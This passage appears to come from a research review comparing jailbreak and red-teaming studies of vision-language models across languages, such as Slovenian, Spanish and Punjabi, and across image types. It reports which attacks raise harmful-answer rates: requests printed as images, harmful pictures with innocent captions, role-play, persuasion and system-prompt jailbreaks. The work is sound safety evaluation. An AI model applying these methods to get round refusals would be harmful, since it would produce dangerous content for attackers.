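| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 72.0% | 78.8% | 41.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 68.0% | 85.3% | 45.7% |

All five models handled at least 78% of the 2023 MM-SafetyBench prompts safely. That may reflect better training for images in general, or training on these particular prompts, which have been public for years. Four of the five did far worse on VLJailbreakBench, a newer set of attacks that other vision-language models had refined over several turns.

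The first two columns cannot show whether images weaken refusals, because the text and image tests contain different requests. Qwen3-VL looks slightly safer with images only because its text average includes a multiple-choice test of social bias, on which it scored 45%. Without that test, its text average would be 89%, and it would look less safe with images.

The deliberate attacks are even harder to compare. GPT-5.2 had an average safety score of 97.2% on three sets of image attacks, but it withstood all 30 text attacks on only 6 of 100 requests. This does not mean that images made it safer, because the text test was stricter. A request counted as safe there only if all 30 attacks failed, and some attacks adapted to the model's answers over several turns. The image test scored each prompt separately and used only ready-made attacks, because Ma and colleagues judged adaptive image attacks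 too slow and unstable to run.

A model's refusals can depend on the task the user requests, even when the image is the same. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares harmful questions about an image with requests to mark the target's location in it. All five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, refused the location requests less often on each of three test sets. Inability to find the target cannot explain the lower refusal rates, because the scoring counted an empty answer as a refusal.

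## What happens when language and image are varied together?

Two studies vary language and image together, and they reached opposite results for images. When Derner and Batistič printed harmful requests as images in June 2025, models gave harmful answers most often in lower-resource languages. In 2026, Shi and colleagues used images that carried most of the harm, and attacks succeeded more often in English and Chinese than in eight other languages. Both results could be right, because the studies share no lower-resource language, use different kinds of image, and test mostly different models.

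### Whole requests printed as images

Derner and Batistič drew their requests from AttaQ, a public set of 1,402 harmful requests covering seven kinds of harm. Each of their three samples has 20 requests of each kind, or 140 in total. With seven languages, four conditions and three models, that made 35,280 answers. Two of the conditions compare a typed request with the same request as a typographic image. The table gives the average attack success rate in text, then in images:

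| Language | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% → 5% | 11% → 4% | 2% → 3% |
| German | 2% → 19% | 5% → 5% | 4% → 7% |
| French | 1% → 13% | 4% → 8% | 1% → 4% |
| Spanish | 1% → 10% | 2% → 4% | 1% → 2% |
| Czech | 1% → 15% | 4% → 19% | 2% → 22% |
| Slovenian | 2% → 21% | 5% → 22% | 9% → 29% |
| Valencian | 1% → 32% | 3% → 6% | 5% → 16% |

They count Czech, Slovenian and Valencian (the Catalan of the Valencia region) as lower-resource. Averaged over the three models, typed requests succeeded 3.6% of the time in these languages and 2.9% in the other four. Requests presented as images succeeded 20.2% of the time in the lower-resource languages and 7.0% in the others. A test that used only typed text would have shown almost no difference between the two groups.

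Individual languages don't always follow the grouping. On GPT-4.1 mini, German images succeeded more often than Czech ones. Valencian images had the highest success rate of any language on that model, at 32%, but only 6% on Llama 4 Scout.

The refusal rates help explain the increases. On GPT-4.1 mini in Slovenian, success rose by 19 points from text to images, while the refusal rate fell from 79% to 54%. In Valencian, success rose by 31 points and the refusal rate fell by 32. Unless many answers counted as both a refusal and a success, the model gave harmful rather than confused answers to most of the requests it stopped refusing, so it could evidently read many of the images.

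Images raised the success rate in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and language, though some of the rises were only 1 or 2 points (about four to eight answers out of 420). The clearest exception is Llama 4 Scout in English, where the rate fell from 11% with typed text to 4% with images. Chance is unlikely to explain this fall, which has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points. Trouble reading the images is also an unlikely explanation, since the refusal rate rose from 74% to 84%. The 11% may be the unusual figure, because Llama 4 Scout did worse in English than in any other language when the text was typed, while its rate for English images was the same as for Spanish ones.

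The other two conditions add a jailbreak to the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The jailbreak was always in English and mentioned that the request might arrive as an image, which makes an image sent without typed text less ambiguous. With the jailbreak, Slovenian images still succeeded far more often than Slovenian text on GPT-4.1 mini (21% against 1%), and English images still succeeded less often than English text on Llama 4 Scout (14% against 21%). The ambiguity therefore probably explains neither result. The jailbreak also seems to have backfired on GPT-4.1 mini, where images succeeded less often with it in six of the seven languages.

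### Harm in the image or in the words

*Lingua-SafetyBench* divides its 100,440 image-text pairs by whether the harm comes from the image or the text. In the image-dominant half, the typed question sounds innocent on its own. For example, it might ask what some laboratory containers are for when the image is about making drugs. In the text-dominant half, the question is harmful and the image is not.

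Shi and colleagues sent these pairs to 11 open models with between 2 and 12 billion parameters. They averaged the success rates over seven groups, made up of four single models and three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models:

| Where the harm mainly lies | English and Chinese | Other eight languages |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 34.4% | 31.7% |
| Typed text | 44.1% | 47.9% |

They attribute the reversal to two weaknesses. In the image-dominant half, a model has to work out the harmful meaning from the image and the question together, which it may do better in English and Chinese. In the text-dominant half, the harm is explicit, so weaker refusal training in the other languages matters more. This explanation fits the averages, but success rates alone can't confirm it.

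The image-dominant half also compares three kinds of image:

| Kind of image | Average success rate | Range over the seven groups |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 21.2% | 17.0% to 30.2% |
| Typographic image | 35.5% | 22.3% to 47.1% |
| Mixed image | 40.1% | 27.1% to 52.9% |

All seven groups show the same order. The comparison is fairly well matched because each mixed image places a picture above a typographic image, although the typed question can differ between versions. Adding a printed phrase to the picture raised the success rate by 19 points, while adding a picture to the phrase raised it by 5. Most of the increase therefore comes from the printed words, perhaps because a short phrase can identify the harm more exactly than a generated picture.

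Shi and colleagues describe the combination as a strong synergy, meaning that the words and picture together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Testing this claim would require a fourth rate, for the typed question with neither a picture nor a phrase.

### How firm is the reversal between languages?

Only English and Chinese count as high-resource in these averages. German, French, Japanese, Spanish and Russian all have a great deal of text available for training, but they are in the other group with Arabic, Finnish and Norwegian. The rates for one model, Qwen2-VL 7B, show how much that group varies:

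| Language | Harm mainly in the image | Harm mainly in the text |
|---|---|---|
| English | 44.4% | 60.5% |
| Chinese | 43.3% | 63.4% |
| German | 41.0% | 66.2% |
| Japanese | 40.0% | 67.7% |
| French | 38.7% | 68.7% |
| Finnish | 36.1% | 77.2% |
| Norwegian | 36.0% | 64.6% |
| Russian | 35.3% | 58.7% |
| Spanish | 34.0% | 61.1% |
| Arabic | 29.3% | 68.7% |

Moving German, French, Japanese, Spanish and Russian into the high-resource group would preserve the reversal for this model. The high-resource group would average 39.5% for images, against 33.8% for the rest, and 63.8% for text, against 70.2%. However, moving Arabic as well would shrink the image gap from 5.7 points to 2.2. Arabic also has a lot of text available, so its low image rate may have more to do with its script than with its resources.

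The pattern also varies between models. Gemma 3 follows the average pattern in the image-dominant half but not in the text-dominant half, where it gave harmful answers to 36.4% of requests in English and Chinese and 29.2% in the other languages. Its higher false refusal rate in those other languages may be part of the reason. Qwen3-VL departs from the average pattern in the image-dominant half, with harmful answers to 26.4% of requests in English and Chinese and 29.8% in the other languages. Qwen2.5-VL's rates in that half are almost equal for the two sets of languages. Only four of the seven groups follow the average pattern in both halves with differences of more than 1 point.

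The published 95% intervals for the two image-dominant averages are narrow, at 34.1–34.7% and 31.6–31.9%. They account for chance variation in the answers but not for the choice of languages and models. Weighting the 11 models equally would cut the image-dominant gap from 2.7 points to 1.8 and raise the text-dominant gap from 3.8 to 5.4, because Qwen3-VL would then count three times.

Shi and colleagues also tested three stronger models: Qwen2.5-VL 72B, Qwen3-VL 32B and Gemini 3. On average, the image-dominant rate was 25.0% in English and Chinese and 21.9% in the other languages. The text-dominant rate was 17.6% in English and Chinese and 29.8% in the other languages. These figures are consistent with a sample of about 3,000 pairs, with only 300 image-dominant pairs in English and Chinese. The 3-point gap in the image-dominant rate could easily be due to chance, but the 12-point gap in the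 text-dominant rate is too large for that.

### The 15-point difference between the halves

Across all languages, the average success rate was 47.2% in the text-dominant half and 32.3% in the image-dominant half. Shi and colleagues suggest that models respond more readily to explicit typed instructions than to harmful cues in pictures. But the halves contain different requests, so this is not a matched effect of channel. Averaging the published rates for InternVL3.5, Llama 3.2 Vision and MiniCPM-V 4.5 shows how much the source matters:

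| Source of the requests | Image: English and Chinese | Image: other languages | Text: English and Chinese | Text: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 42.3% | 38.4% | – | – |
| VLGuard | 43.8% | 39.3% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| XSafety | – | – | 34.3% | 37.1% |
| Newly generated | 23.1% | 20.9% | 51.9% | 56.2% |

In English and Chinese, requests from VLGuard, an existing safety dataset, succeeded more than four times as often in the image-dominant half. The newly generated requests succeeded more than twice as often in the text-dominant half. A different mix of sources could therefore have reversed the 15-point difference. The judge's instructions also described the question as safe in one half and harmful in the other.

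The language comparison is more reliable. In every source, the success rate is higher in English and Chinese when the harm is in the image and lower when it is in the text, so the mix of sources can't explain the reversal in these three models.

Shi and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison when they tested the same three models without the related pictures. Removing the pictures cut the success rate of harmful typed questions from 44% to 19% in English and Chinese, but only from 48% to 28% in the other languages. Related pictures therefore narrowed the language gap from 9 points to 4. In Derner and Batistič's test, putting the request into an image widened the gap. The results may differ because Derner and Batistič's image replaces the typed words, while a related picture only adds context to them.

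### Why the two studies may disagree

The two studies share only English, German, French and Spanish, so their results can't be compared for any lower-resource language. Within those four, the studies disagree mostly about English. Across the three models Derner and Batistič tested, image attacks succeeded 4% of the time in English and 8% in the other three languages. In Shi and colleagues' tests of Qwen2-VL 7B, the image-dominant rate was 44.4% in English and 37.9% in the other three languages.

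Both studies tested a version of Qwen2-VL, but Derner and Batistič tested the larger one and found only a small gap (3% in English against 4.3%), which could be chance. Most of the difference they found in the shared languages comes from GPT-4.1 mini (5% against 14%), which Shi and colleagues did not test. Different languages and models may therefore explain much of the conflict.

The kind of image probably matters too. Derner and Batistič print the whole request in the image, so a model that can read the text has the full request. Shi and colleagues' typographic images contain only a key phrase, which the model has to connect with a mild typed question. If a model's Slovenian is good enough to read a plain request but not to make that connection, it could look less safe than in English on the first test and safer on the second.

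The requests also cover different subjects. Discrimination had the highest average success rate in Derner and Batistič's image condition (17%), while hate speech was generally among the less successful categories in *Lingua-SafetyBench*.

### What scripts can explain

Derner and Batistič used only languages in the Latin script, while four of Shi and colleagues' ten languages use other scripts. *Benchmarking and Boosting Multilingual Capabilities of LVLMs via OCR-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models read different scripts, but doesn't test safety. Its benchmark has the same content in ten languages, and two of its tasks come both as typed text and as words printed in an image. The current version, from 2026, covers ten models, which consistently read Arabic and Thai worse than English and Chinese.

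On college-level multiple-choice questions, they measured how much each model's score varied between languages by dividing the standard deviation by the average. For Qwen3-VL 8B, this variation rose from 6% when the questions were typed to 22% when they were printed in images. For GPT-5, it rose only from 1% to 4%. Supplying the exact words alongside the image reduced Qwen3-VL 8B's variation to about 4%. Smaller models therefore seem to have more trouble reading some languages in images, and Shi and colleagues' main tests used small models.

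Script cannot explain everything. With Qwen2-VL 7B, German, French and Spanish also had lower image-dominant rates than English, although all four use the Latin alphabet. In the picture-only condition, the image contains no words, so only the typed question changes between languages.

### What the choice of model can explain

Malik and colleagues provide the best evidence that changing only the model can reverse the pattern. They sent the same requests in 12 languages to three open models. In typed text, PALO gave unsafe answers to only 6% of requests in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, while PALO and PARROT gave unsafe answers to 24 to 33% of requests in well-resourced languages that the models cover well. By contrast, Qwen3-VL had its lowest rate in English (3%) and its highest in Bengali (16%).

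The models also responded differently to typographic images. PALO's unsafe rate reached 35% with English words in the image but was between 0 and 4% with Bengali, Hindi or Urdu words, although it rarely refused those requests. Qwen3-VL's rates ranged from 5 to 16%, with no such drop outside English. Both models received the same requests and translations, so these can't explain why the models differ.

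Tests with photographs show no more consistent a pattern across languages. Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *MSTS*, wrote questions that become dangerous only when combined with a photograph, such as whether to drink "this" beside a picture of bleach. They tested two models, both available in August 2024, in 11 languages. GPT-4o gave no unsafe answers in any language. MiniCPM-V 2.6 gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of 200 questions in English, 0.5% in Chinese and 36.5% in Hindi, where its answers often began with "yes". MiniCPM-V 2.6 was therefore safer in English and Chinese, both high-resource languages, than in Hindi, even though the danger depended on the picture.

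*Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, November 2026) extended this test to Japanese. It compared each photograph question with a typed version that named the object, using 80 questions in each channel for each of five models. Pooled over the models, about 10.7% of answers were unsafe in each channel. Photographs mainly made answers less useful, with acceptable answers falling from about 67% to 48%.

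Their English comparison used only the photograph questions, so it cannot measure an interaction between language and channel. Even so, the effect of switching to Japanese depended on the model:

| Model | Unsafe answers in English | Unsafe answers in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| InternVL3 | 11.2% | 23.8% |
| LLM-JP-4-VL | 18.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 3.8% | 10.0% |

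Noe and colleagues call this comparison preliminary because one of them rated all the English answers, while two native speakers rated the Japanese ones and a third settled disagreements. The fall for LLM-JP-4-VL, a Japanese model, seems to come from extremely short answers that said too little to be harmful.

### An experiment that would decide

To find out why the studies disagree, researchers would need to send the same requests in both kinds of image to models from both studies. They could translate about 1,000 AttaQ requests into German, Slovenian, Finnish, Arabic and Serbian. Serbian is especially useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so researchers could change the script of a printed sentence without changing its language or wording.

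Each request would appear in five versions:

1. The whole request as typed text.
2. The whole request as an image, with no typed text.
3. The same image with a neutral typed instruction in the same language.
4. The same image with that instruction in English.
5. A key phrase as an image, with a mild typed question.

The second version reproduces Derner and Batistič's images. The fourth uses the mixed-language condition from Malik and colleagues, who found that an English instruction raised the rate of unsafe responses in several languages. The fifth reproduces Shi and colleagues' typographic images.

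Testing Qwen2-VL 7B and 72B would link the two studies, and including Qwen3-VL and current commercial models would show whether the answer still applies to newer models. Native speakers would label a sample of answers as harmful, refused or neither, without knowing which model or version had produced them. In a separate test, each model would be asked to copy out the printed words.

Image reading and safety need separate scores because a model that misreads an image can still give an unsafe answer. Noe and colleagues found 38 answers in which a model had clearly misidentified the photograph. Of these, 25 were harmless but useless, 9 were unsafe and 4 were both safe and useful.

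Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Kind of image | On the same model, Slovenian has a higher success rate than English with whole requests but a lower one with key phrases |
| Script | Serbian succeeds less often in Cyrillic than in Latin letters, and the model makes more copying errors in Cyrillic |
| Model | The order of the languages changes between models in every version |
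| Choice of languages | Slovenian does worse than English while Finnish does better, on the same model and with the same kind of image |

Several of these could be true at once, so the analysis should estimate how the effects of language, image and model depend on one another. With 1,000 requests and success rates near 20%, the margin of error on one interaction between two languages and two channels would be about 5 percentage points, and usually less because the requests are matched. That would be precise enough to detect an effect like the one Derner and Batistič found for Slovenian, but probably not one as small as Shi and colleagues' 2.7-point image gap.

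A much easier first step would be to break down the existing *Lingua-SafetyBench* answers by both language and image type. If English and Chinese have higher success rates even for images without words, difficulty reading text in images cannot fully explain the difference.

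## Do English and Spanish expose different weaknesses in the same model?

In the most detailed comparison of the two languages, switching from English to Spanish lowered the average attack success rate, but by very different amounts for different models. Ford and colleagues published the comparison in May 2026, after testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Mistral's Pixtral Large and Alibaba's Qwen Omni in US English and Mexican Spanish. Their main conclusions are that verbal tactics such as role-play are less effective in Spanish while harmful pictures are more effective, and that the models' safety ranking changes with the language. The ranking did change, although differences between the raters may have contributed. The claim about tactics and pictures is less well supported, because the figures behind it measure relative changes, not absolute ones.

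English and Spanish both have a great deal of training text, so models are unlikely to fail in either because they cannot understand the request. Results are therefore much less complicated than in Urdu or Yoruba by models that appear safe only because they misunderstood.

### Success rates in the four conditions

The 363 scenarios, each with a typed version and a version with an image, come from the 2025 study *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*. Translation into Spanish made four versions of each. The four models gave 5,808 answers between October 2025 and January 2026. Nine Americans rated every English answer and nine Mexicans rated every Spanish one, which makes 52,272 ratings. Any rating above 1, including "mildly harmful", counts as a success:

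| Model | English, text | Spanish, text | English, images | Spanish, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% | 10.9% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 10.5% | 18.6% | 12.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 33.3% | 45.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 36.4% | 31.9% | 34.8% |
| Average | 28.8% | 23.1% | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The paper reports 22.6% as the average for Spanish images, but that is the Spanish rate for both channels combined. The four rates in the Spanish image column average 22.0%.

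Spanish lowered the average attack success rate by 5.7 percentage points in text and 4.7 points with images. The interaction between language and channel is therefore only 1 point, so it seems unlikely that image attacks in general become more effective in Spanish. Most of that point comes from Pixtral Large, where the success rate fell by 22.1 points in text and 14.8 with images. On Claude and Qwen Omni, switching to Spanish favoured text attacks slightly more than image attacks.

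Ford and colleagues also report that Spanish makes models more sensitive to the input channel. They found a credible difference between text and images on all four models in Spanish, but only on Pixtral Large in English. They call a difference credible when its 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability under the statistical model's assumptions, excludes zero. The contrast between the languages looks less dramatic in the sizes of the gaps. The gap between text and images ranged from 1.5 to 2.6 points in Spanish, while in English it was under 1.5 points for three models and 9.9 for Pixtral Large. The largest gap therefore shrank in Spanish, and the small ones grew by about a point at most.

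### Do verbal tactics lose force in Spanish?

The evidence for this claim is a set of odds ratios. For each tactic, the statistical analysis compares the odds of success with those of "adding noise", the tactic of surrounding a request with distractions. It does so in each language, and the last column divides the Spanish figure by the English one:

| Tactic | English, compared with noise | Spanish, compared with noise | Spanish divided by English |
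|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 3.21 | 1.46 | 0.45 |
| Ignoring instructions | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Response priming | 2.10 | 1.17 | 0.56 |
| Strategic framing | 1.74 | 1.02 | 0.59 |
| Refusal suppression | 1.27 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

The ratio of 0.45 in the last column means only that role-play's advantage over noise was smaller in Spanish than in English. It doesn't establish that role-play itself was less effective in Spanish, although Ford and colleagues report the column as showing this for all five tactics. Suppose role-play has odds of 0.32 in both languages, a success rate of about 24%. If noise has odds of 0.10 in English and 0.22 in Spanish, the odds ratios are 3.2 and 1.45, almost exactly the published ones, even though role-play is equally effective in both languages. The same ratios would also appear if noise had odds of 0.10 in both languages and role-play fell to 0.145 in Spanish.

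The published tables do not give success rates by tactic and language, but they allow a rough estimate of the absolute changes. On the log-odds scale, the change for a tactic is

$$L + r - \bar{r}$$

where $L$ is the average effect of switching to Spanish, $r$ is the tactic's change relative to noise, and $\bar{r}$ is the average of $r$ over all 363 scenarios. For $L$, the closest published figures are the effects of Spanish on each model's harm ratings: 0.05 for Claude, −0.59 for GPT-5, −0.95 for Pixtral Large and 0.28 for Qwen Omni. These average −0.30. Weighting the tactics by their number of scenarios gives −0.58 for $\bar{r}$.

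For role-play, $r$ is −0.79 (the logarithm of 0.45), so the estimate is

$$-0.30 - 0.79 + 0.58 = -0.51$$

which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.60. So role-play probably did lose force in Spanish, though less than 0.45 suggests. The other four tactics come out between 0.70 and 0.81. Noise, for which $r$ is zero, comes out at about 1.3, meaning that it became more effective.

These estimates use a value of $L$ from a different outcome and assume that the tactics were spread evenly over the other features of the scenarios. A different value of $L$ would multiply all the odds ratios by the same factor. Still, noise in a typed prompt, typically random characters and capital letters scattered through a question, is itself a verbal tactic. If noise became more effective in Spanish, then "verbal tactics weaken" is too broad, and a claim about role-play would fit the results better.

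Role-play was also the only one of the five credibly more effective than noise in English, but it was not credibly more effective in Spanish. The main text gives its advantage as 3.14 without specifying a language. That is close to the appendix's estimate for English, while the figure for both languages combined is 2.16.

### Do harmful pictures gain force?

The figure for pictures is relative too. Ford and colleagues write that harmful pictures with harmless captions were credibly more effective in Spanish, with an odds ratio of 1.58. Their appendix compares the three ways of using an image, with text inside the image as the reference. The last column applies the same rough calculation as before:

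| Construction | Scenarios | English, compared with text in the image | Spanish, compared with text in the image | Estimated absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text inside the image | 89 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Harmful text, harmless image | 211 | 1.92 | 2.07 | 0.71 |
| Harmful picture, harmless caption | 63 | 1.38 | 2.19 | 1.04 |

Dividing 2.19 by 1.38 gives the reported 1.58, apart from rounding. Harmful pictures therefore became more effective relative to text inside images, but their own effectiveness changed by an estimated factor of only roughly 1.04. They seem to have stayed about as effective while the other constructions became less effective.

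The choice of reference makes the contrast between words and pictures look sharper than it is. Noise, the reference for tactics, did better in Spanish than any of the five tactics compared with it, so they all appear to weaken. Text inside images, the reference for constructions, did worst of the three, so the other two appear to strengthen. If role-play were the reference, the other main tactics would all appear to strengthen in Spanish, and if harmful pictures were the reference, the other two constructions would appear to weaken. Each reference comes first in alphabetical order, which is the default in R, the software the researchers used, and nothing suggests that they chose the references for this effect.

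Another problem with the 1.58 estimate is that it seems to pool two versions of each of the 63 harmful-picture scenarios, one with the picture and one typed without it. The analysis lets the effect of a construction vary with language but apparently not with channel. If the typed versions also held up well in Spanish, the reason would be the scenarios' subject or wording, not the picture. Ford and colleagues have published their ratings, so anyone could test the claim directly by comparing the two versions in each language.

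A narrower version of the claim still holds. Role-play lost more effectiveness in Spanish than the average tactic, and scenarios built around harmful pictures lost less than the other constructions. The intervals for both relative changes are fairly narrow (0.36 to 0.56 for role-play and 1.33 to 1.87 for harmful pictures), but they probably understate the uncertainty.

*GPT-Red* (2026), an article about automated red-teaming from Appen, the researchers' employer, repeats that role-play became less effective in Spanish and harmful pictures more effective. It does not mention that both figures are relative to a reference. Appen sells multilingual red-teaming, so it has an interest in the conclusion that English tests are not enough.

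### Does the ranking of the models change?

With text and images combined, the success rates were:

| Model | English | Spanish | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% | −18.5 |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% | +4.4 |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% | −6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% | +0.1 |

Pixtral Large is the most vulnerable model in English, while Qwen Omni is the most vulnerable in Spanish. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single correction to the English rates could produce the Spanish ones, because applying the same correction to every model would leave the models in the same order.

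Pixtral Large's lead over Qwen Omni went from 19.3 points in English to −3.6 in Spanish, and its own 18.5-point fall accounts for about four-fifths of that reversal. Qwen Omni's rise is much less certain. Its odds of a higher harm rating were 1.33 times as great in Spanish as in English, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.16, so the results are also compatible with no change or a small fall. If Qwen Omni had stayed at its English rate of 31.2%, it would have been almost level with Pixtral Large in Spanish.

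It is also unclear which model is worse in Spanish. The published interval for the comparison excludes a tie, but it draws on nine ratings of each answer. If each answer counted as one observation, the margin of error for the difference would be about 5 points, given 726 answers per model and rates near 34%. Using the same scenarios for both models reduces that margin, but a 3.6-point lead could still reverse with a new set of answers. This kind of chance variation is far too small to explain the collapse of the 19-point gap.

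The paper gives less attention to a second change in the models' ranking. GPT-5 was clearly more vulnerable than Claude in English, with about twice the odds of a successful attack, but the two were level in Spanish. GPT-5 was credibly safer on typed Spanish requests (10.5% against 12.3%), while Claude was safer when the Spanish request came with an image. The paper's description of Claude as consistently the most resistant model therefore doesn't hold for typed Spanish requests.

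Some figures in the main text do not match the tables. The text gives Qwen Omni's odds of a higher harm rating as 0.70 times Pixtral Large's in English and 1.29 times in Spanish. The tables confirm 1.29, but 0.70 is the figure for both languages together and the English figure is 0.38, so the reversal is larger than the text implies. The text also gives odds ratios of 0.38 and 0.53 for the fall in success on Pixtral Large and GPT-5. In the appendix, these are changes relative to Claude in the condition with images. This matters little, since Claude's rates hardly changed. The direct language effects on the two models' harm ratings were similar, at 0.39 and 0.55.

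### Could the raters explain the differences?

Every comparison between the languages is also a comparison between two groups of raters. Ford and colleagues kept nine of their 12 American raters to match the Mexican panel by age and gender. Each panel has three people in each of three age groups, with four men and five women overall.

Their main defence is that uniformly lenient raters would shift every model in the same direction and so could not reverse a ranking. (The paper's wording is muddled at this point. It calls the results "consistent with" uniform leniency, and it expects lenient raters to give higher harm ratings. The opposite is presumably meant in both places.)

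The argument is sound for uniform leniency, but leniency can also depend on what an answer contains. Take two invented models, with 100 answers each. Some of their answers are crude fiction and others are usable instructions for a crime. One panel counts all of these as harmful, while a second panel counts all the instructions but only a quarter of the fiction:

| | Crude fiction | Usable instructions | Harmful, first panel | Harmful, second panel |
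|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Model B | 8 | 22 | 30 | 24 |

The first panel rates Model A as worse and the second rates Model B as worse, although both judge the same answers. If the second panel is more lenient towards fiction, role-play would also look less effective there, since it is the tactic most likely to produce fiction. This one difference between the panels could therefore both change the ranking and make role-play seem weak.

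The American raters themselves provide some evidence that this can happen. Published English rates based on all 12 of them are higher than those based on the nine: 19.1% for Claude, 26.6% for GPT-5, 54.9% for Pixtral Large and 33.9% for Qwen Omni. If both sets of rates describe the same answers, as seems likely, simple subtraction gives the rates for the other three raters:

| Model | Nine raters in the comparison | Other three raters, calculated |
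|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 52% |
| Pixtral Large | 50% | 68% |
| Qwen Omni | 31% | 42% |

The nine raters found harm in Qwen Omni's answers much more often than in GPT-5's, while the other three found it more often in GPT-5's. So two groups of Americans ranked the models in opposite orders even though the language was the same. This is probably because GPT-5 almost never refused outright, while Qwen Omni did in about 40% of cases. Raters have little to disagree about when a model flatly refuses, but one may find a cautious, full answer harmless while another finds it mildly harmful, which is enough to count as a success.

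Leaving out three raters changed GPT-5's English rate by more than switching to Spanish did. A reversal between two panels is therefore weaker evidence of a difference between languages than the argument about uniform leniency implies. However, three people are a small group, and these three may have been unusual. The comparison also does not show that the Mexican panel differed from the American one in the same way.

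Research on culture and safety ratings also gives some reason to expect differences that depend on content. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reanalysed eight datasets of safety ratings, grouping the raters into cultural zones, which are sets of countries with similar values in a worldwide survey. In six of the datasets, a rater's zone helped to predict the ratings even after allowing for factors such as age and gender, so matching the panels on age and gender would not have removed the effect of culture. The researchers also estimate that about 10% of the items would be wrongly labelled safe if the raters did not represent enough cultures.

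General leniency is a less likely explanation. Where cultural zones improved the predictions, they accounted for only about 5% of the variation between raters on average. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people in the US and UK rated AI-generated images on a scale from 0 to 4. Latino raters gave an average of 0.90 and White raters 0.77, so the Latino group was slightly stricter. These raters are a poor stand-in for Mexicans reading Spanish text, but the result doesn't support the idea that Mexican raters would be lenient in general. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports that demographic groups also differ in how they use a harmfulness scale, which matters here because so much depends on whether a rater gives a 1 or a 2.

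Both panels would have to judge the same answers to separate the effect of the raters from the effect of the language. For example, the Mexican raters could score Spanish translations of Pixtral Large's English answers, and the researchers could then compare the panels separately for fiction, instructions and other kinds of content. A simpler check, possible with the published ratings, is to count only ratings of 3 or more as successful attacks. If the attack success rate for Pixtral Large still fell by a similar proportion in Spanish, disagreement over mild harm could not be the main cause.

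The relative figures for tactics and pictures are less sensitive to how strict each panel was. A uniformly lenient panel would lower the odds for role-play and for noise by the same factor, which would cancel when one is divided by the other. However, a relative figure cannot show that pictures became more effective in Spanish. An absolute figure could, but only if the two panels were equally strict.

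### What would English-centred safety training predict?

Ford and colleagues attribute their results, including the weaker effect of role-play in Spanish, to human feedback that is tied to English rhetoric and image processing that depends less on language. This explanation does not obviously predict the role-play result. If English feedback teaches a model to recognise and refuse role-play jailbreaks only in English, they should succeed more often in Spanish. This is the usual reading of "mismatched generalisation", and the early studies of translated requests seemed to confirm it. Ford and colleagues cite several of those studies in support of their account and describe a model tuned to recognise these patterns in English but not in Spanish, although such a model should be more vulnerable to role-play in Spanish.

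Their account works only if "sensitivity" to English rhetoric means susceptibility. The same feedback also teaches a model to be helpful, which includes playing a character when asked and accepting a user's stated reasons. If the model learned this most thoroughly in English, an English persona would make it less likely to refuse than a Spanish one would. That would explain why English role-play succeeded more often.

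Training probably makes English role-play both easier to recognise and more persuasive. An account that includes both effects can explain either lower or higher success in Spanish, depending on which effect is stronger, so the observed fall does not confirm it. Among individual models, success fell on Pixtral Large and GPT-5, stayed level on Claude and rose on Qwen Omni, but none of the companies has disclosed enough about its training data to show whether the amount of English feedback follows that order.

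The published analysis also assumes that Spanish changes the effectiveness of role-play equally for all four models. Pixtral Large accounted for 45% of the successful English attacks, so the drop in role-play's effectiveness may reflect this model more than the others. Estimating each tactic's effect separately for each model would show whether the models share a pattern.

Evidence from other languages is mixed. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) compared plain harmful requests in Indian languages with versions that added persuasion. Persuasion raised the success rate by an average of 31.6 percentage points on Gemma 3 4B and 39.1 on Qwen3 8B, and by 11.0 on Llama 3.1 8B, where plain requests already succeeded often. Verbal tactics such as persuasion can work outside English, at least on small open models, but these figures do not show whether they work as well as in English.

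One of its smaller tests suggests that the difference may come from the language of the answer rather than the language of the prompt. Persuasive Punjabi prompts about illegal activities succeeded 68.9% of the time, and 82.2% when the model had to answer in English. The comparison of English and Spanish changed the language of both the prompt and the answer, so role-play might be just as persuasive in Spanish while the models write tamer or less detailed answers in that language. Asking for English answers to the Spanish prompts would separate the two effects.

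Translating the prompts directly into Spanish could also have weakened role-play more than pictures. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* compared machine-translated prompts with conversations led by native speakers of four African languages. The native speakers got harmful responses 75.8% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the translated prompts. Success also varied between people working in the same language, which suggests that skill and strategy matter as well as correct wording. People writing their own role-play in Spanish might therefore do better than the translated prompts.

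Images may not escape the influence of language. Ford and colleagues cite Derner and Batistič to support the idea that they do, but that study found that printing a request as an image had the largest effect in lower-resource languages. Text inside an image is still text in some language. A picture without words is more likely to be unaffected by language, but the model must still connect it with a caption, which the translators put into Spanish.

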